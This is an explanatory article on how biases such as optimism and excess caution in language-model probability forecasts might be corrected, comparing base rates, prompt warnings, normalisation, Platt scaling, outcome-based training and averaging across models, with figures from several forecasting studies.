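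These benchmarks include almost no questions about personal plans, and such questions are often conditional. Someone might ask whether a bakery would survive if its owner took out a second loan, which can lead the model to imagine a chain of events. About a year before November 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models were significantly worse at conditional questions than at ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is preparing a new test that partly uses the strategy game *Freeciv*. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and replay it many times to get a true probability, which they can compare with the model's forecast.

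## Can these errors be corrected?

Developers can correct an error in a model's forecasts without knowing whether it came from novels, news or post-training, but they need to know its direction, because a correction for optimism would make a pessimistic model worse. Remedies range from adding a sentence to the prompt to training the model further. Most of the measured gains come from correcting excessive caution or a lean towards "yes". Nobody appears to have tested whether any of these remedies reduces a bias towards good outcomes on questions with known answers.

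### Supplying a base rate

OptimismBench includes 15 control items that give enough information for an exact answer. Some state a rate, such as a graduate programme's 25% admission rate, and others are simple puzzles about dice or cards. Cho and Koshiyama report that every model gave the right figure, with no Skew. They conclude that models distort probabilities only when they have to construct them rather than retrieve them.

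The control shows that models can read a number and subtract it from 100, but not that they would find the right number themselves. Suppose that 50% of new food businesses last five years, along with 65% of bakeries and 35% of businesses funded only by the owner's savings. All three rates apply to Maya, who put her last savings into a bakery. A model biased toward happy endings could choose 65% and reasonably justify it by noting that her business is a bakery.

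Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, gives an example of how much the choice matters. Murphy's system, the Bayesian Linguistic Forecaster, searches the web in up to ten steps, and at each step it records a probability and the evidence for and against. One question was whether the website WorldAtlas would show the name "Gulf of America" before July 2025. In one run, the system first noted that fewer than 1% of attempts to rename places succeed, and put the chance at 5%. After reading that the US president had ordered the change, it raised the forecast to 65%. Its final forecast was 28%, because sites with static maps take years to update them. The answer was no, but the average forecast across five runs was 57%.

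Murphy also gave the system base rates for ForecastBench's database questions. They made almost no difference, because the system found better data by searching. Submitted as forecasts by themselves, the rates still scored 58.3 on the Brier Index, compared with 50 for always answering 50% and 62.7 for the full system.

A well-chosen base rate could correct any of the four errors that fiction conventions could cause, because it replaces the model's expectations with the frequency observed in real cases. But such base rates are hardest to find for unusual personal plans, where fiction conventions seem most likely to bias the model.

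### Warning the model

Cho and Koshiyama also told GPT-5.4 that AI systems often overestimate good outcomes and underestimate bad ones, and asked it to correct for this. Its mean estimate fell from 49.5 to 46.0. They interpret this as removing about a third of the model's Skew of +10.

A correction for optimism should lower a model's estimates of success and raise its estimates of failure, so the average of the two should stay about the same rather than fall. The example below starts from answers close to GPT-5.4's usual ones.

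| | P(success) | P(failure) | Average answer | Skew | Combined estimate of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the warning | 55% | 55% | 55% | +10 | 50% |
| Every answer lowered | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | +3 | 50% |
| Optimism reduced | 51.5% | 58.5% | 55% | +10 | 46.5% |

The reported fall looks more like the second row than the third, but the model could have lowered only its success estimates, which would be a partial correction. Cho and Koshiyama do not give separate results for the two questions after the warning, so the cause remains unclear. If the mean covers both questions equally, a fall of 3.5 points would reduce Skew by 7 points, not by a third. The starting figure of 49.5 is also puzzling, since GPT-5.4 averaged 54.2% for success and 55.5% for failure in the pilot.

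A warning about optimism could make some estimates less accurate even if it worked as intended. GPT-5.6-Sol already underestimated how long many cancer patients would live, and such a warning would probably lower its estimates further. Asking for accuracy without saying which way to adjust would be safer, but OptimismBench's standard instructions already include ignoring whether an outcome is good or bad.

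### Asking about both outcomes

A user can ask for the probabilities of success and failure separately, then divide each by their sum. If a model gives success 60% and failure 55%, the sum is 115%, so:

60 / 115 ≈ 52% and 55 / 115 ≈ 48%

Normalising rescales a model's probabilities for success and failure so that they add up to 100%. It doesn't correct optimistic forecasts that already add up to 100%, such as 80% for success and 20% for failure when the real chance is even.

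Asking both questions does help with a model that overrates whatever outcome the question names. Suppose it adds five points to every answer. For an event with a 2% chance, it would answer 7% for the event and 103% for its absence, or 100% if its answers are capped. For an event with a 20% chance, it would answer 25% and 85%. Normalising turns the 25% into 22.7%, while averaging the direct answer with the one implied by the opposite question gives the correct figure, (25 + 15) / 2 = 20%. The choice of method therefore matters most for unlikely events, including the dramatic dangers that fiction might lead a model to exaggerate.

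Cho and Koshiyama suggest a different correction for models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose estimates averaged 43.4% for success and 48.9% for failure. They recommend raising only the success estimate, which would bring it to 51.1%, whereas normalising both estimates would bring it to 47.0%. Both methods make the estimates sum to 100%, but the scenarios are invented, so there are no outcomes to show which method is more accurate.

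### Stretching and shifting forecasts

When a forecaster has a record on past questions, a researcher can fit a formula that adjusts its future answers. The most common one is Platt scaling:

logit(p′) = a · logit(p) + b

Here p is the original forecast, p′ is the corrected one, and logit(p) is the natural logarithm of the odds, p / (1 − p). The slope *a* pushes forecasts away from 50% if it is above 1 and pulls them towards 50% if it is between 0 and 1. The shift *b* multiplies the odds of every "yes" by the same factor; for example, a *b* of −0.41 cuts the odds by a third.

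| Original forecast | Stretched (a = 1.73, b = 0) | Shifted (a = 1, b = −0.41) |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | 3% |
| 20% | 8% | 14% |
| 50% | 50% | 40% |
| 60% | 67% | 50% |
| 80% | 92% | 73% |

In Platt scaling, a negative *b* corrects a lean towards "yes", but it cannot correct a lean towards good outcomes. Suppose a model's optimism multiplies the odds of every good outcome by 1.5, and the model gives a 60% chance both to a ceasefire and to a bankruptcy. The ceasefire forecast should fall to 50% and the bankruptcy forecast should rise to 69%. Platt scaling uses only the original probability, so it must give both events the same new forecast.

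The formula needs another term that changes sign with desirability:

logit(p′) = a · logit(p) + b − c · v

The label *v* is +1 if "yes" is the good outcome, −1 if it is the bad one, and 0 if it is neither. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0 and *c* = 0.41, the formula makes both corrections in the example. If fitting the formula to past questions gave a negative *c*, that would mean the model was too pessimistic.

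Murphy's system has a similar term, which adds a separate shift for each source of questions because the model tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on those from an economic database. Fitting also penalises large shifts, so that a source with few questions does not get an extreme correction. Replacing the source labels with good, bad and neutral would give the formula above, but forecasting benchmarks lack those labels.

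### Measured gains from averaging and calibration

The investment firm Bridgewater built a system that averages ten forecasts and then moves the average further from 50%. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) tested each step on 498 ForecastBench questions, mainly using OpenAI's o3.

| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.1182 |
| Average of ten forecasts | 0.1140 |
| Average of ten, then Platt scaling | 0.1076 |

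They set the slope to √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work, rather than fitting it to these questions, and they used no shift. The improvement therefore comes from moving forecasts further from 50%. Without a shift, the correction cannot remove a bias towards "yes".

Alur and colleagues argue that models are too cautious, probably because of post-training, and often give about 60% to an event with an 85% chance. Changing the prompt did little to fix this. In one case, o3 worked out that a 14-year-old swimming record had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, but lowered its forecast to 97% in case something unexpected happened. The problem is not unique to models, since superforecasters' combined forecasts also improved when stretched away from 50%, with a best slope of 1.72.

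Stretching forecasts away from 50% helps only if the original forecast is on the right side of 50%. If optimism leads a model to forecast 70% for an event with a 50% chance, a slope of 1.73 raises the forecast to 81%, and the expected Brier score worsens from 0.29 to about 0.35. The method can therefore improve the average score on a benchmark while making forecasts about hopeful plans worse. It would also lower a 5% forecast of disaster to 0.6%, which may reduce an exaggeration but would greatly understate the risk if the true figure were 5%.

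A correction may also work less well on new kinds of questions. When Alur and colleagues fitted Platt scaling to a different set of forecasting questions, the score on ForecastBench was 0.1104, about half the improvement they got with the fixed slope. A formula fitted to questions about elections and share prices could transfer even less well to questions about someone's bakery.

Murphy found weaker benefits from calibration. On 400 ForecastBench questions, Platt scaling produced no statistically clear improvement with Gemini 3.1 Pro. In preliminary tests with Kimi K2.5, it raised the Brier Index by 0.72 points when the model was given the market price and 1.48 points when it was not. Adding a shift for each source increased these gains to 0.98 and 1.80. The gains were probably smaller with market prices because those prices are already fairly well calibrated.

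Averaging repeated runs helped Murphy's system, and so did keeping running notes of evidence for and against. The notes raised the Brier Index by 3.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.0 for Gemini 3 Flash, but did not clearly help GPT-5.4. In principle, listing opposing evidence could stop a model from settling on one neat story. But the notes also made repeated runs of the two Gemini models agree more closely, so the gain may have come from steadier forecasts.

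The AIA Forecaster also has a supervisor, a separate agent that reads all ten forecasts, looks for disagreements and searches for facts that could settle them. It replaces the average only when it is highly confident. The supervisor lowered the Brier score to 0.1125 before calibration. When Murphy tried a similar method, it did worse than a simple average. Such a supervisor is unlikely to catch a fiction bias, because if all ten forecasts are biased toward the same happy ending, there is no disagreement to investigate.

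### Training on what happened

Developers can train a model on questions whose outcomes they know, instead of adjusting its answers afterwards. A common reward is the negative Brier score, which is highest on average when the forecast equals the event's true probability, so the model gets no extra reward for encouraging or dramatic answers.

In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 questions made from news events. The model produced eight forecasts for each question, and training favoured the ones that scored better than the group's average. The researchers compared five rewards, all of which are highest on average when the model reports honest probabilities, and tested the trained models on 965 other questions.

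| Version of the model | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.1861 | 11.0 points |
| Brier reward | 0.1648 | 5.7 points |
| Logarithmic reward | 0.1653 | 4.3 points |

Turtel and colleagues also estimated where these large improvements came from. They separated bias (forecasts being too high or too low on average) from random noise and from the useful information in the forecasts. The Brier reward mainly improved the information, while the logarithmic reward reduced noise more than any other reward did. Their measure of bias detects a lean toward "yes" or "no", so it would not show whether the model had become less hopeful.

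Part of the improvement may come from the models learning that the answer to most such questions is "no". The answer was "yes" for 27% of the training questions and 28.5% of the test questions, and the trained models gave many more low probabilities than the original did. Expecting "no" is right for these questions but could make a model too pessimistic about, say, routine operations, where the answer is usually "yes".

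Other studies report gains. According to *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025), earlier work of this kind improved Brier scores by 5% to 10%, although prolonged training can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained agents on live questions for eight days, and their accuracy generally improved when tested daily on the same 500 questions. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) got better results on questions with free-form answers, such as names, by rewarding correct answers as well as good probabilities. The paper suggests that a Brier reward alone does little to encourage a model to explore answers to which it assigns low probability.

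Training on outcomes could in principle correct any error, including one learned from fiction, but only if the error affects the training questions. A model that misjudges the chances of founders and patients will get little correction from questions about tariffs and elections. Questions generated from news could even make the error worse, because they include too many disasters.

It is also unclear how much of the gain requires training. Xu et al. (2026), in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, call for comparing training with such rewards against adjusting the answers afterwards, using the same model, data and amount of computing. If most of the improvement is a simple shift towards "no", an adjustment such as Platt scaling could achieve it with far less computing.

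### Averaging different models

Averaging reduces errors that differ between forecasts and leaves the errors they share. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, give the exact relationship for squared error:

error of the average = average error − disagreement

Disagreement here is the average squared distance between each forecast and the group's average. Suppose three models put the chance of a ceasefire at 58%, 60% and 62%, and the true chance is 50%. Their average is 60%, which is ten points too high. The disagreement improves the Brier score by only about 0.0003, while the shared error worsens it by 0.01. If the forecasts had been 40%, 50% and 60%, their average would have been exactly right.

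Under the standard formula, *k* equally accurate forecasters whose errors have a correlation of *r* are equivalent to *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*) independent ones. At the correlation of 0.77 that Spiro found, three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for any number of models with that correlation. Averaging may help somewhat more than this, since shared luck probably inflates the correlation.

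Aitchison and colleagues looked for the best combination of five forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. The best combination had two forecasts from a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained on forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy on its own, but its forecasts were less like the others', and replacing it worsened the combined forecast more than replacing any other model. Models that differ this much may still share a bias from fiction if they were all trained on similar collections of stories.

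Combining a model's forecasts with human ones can help because people and models make some different mistakes. On 1,610 harder questions from a prediction market, the AIA Forecaster scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111, while a weighted average of the two scored 0.106 (lower is better). Averaging cannot correct a mistake that traders and models share, such as when both overestimated Russia's chances of capturing places in Ukraine.
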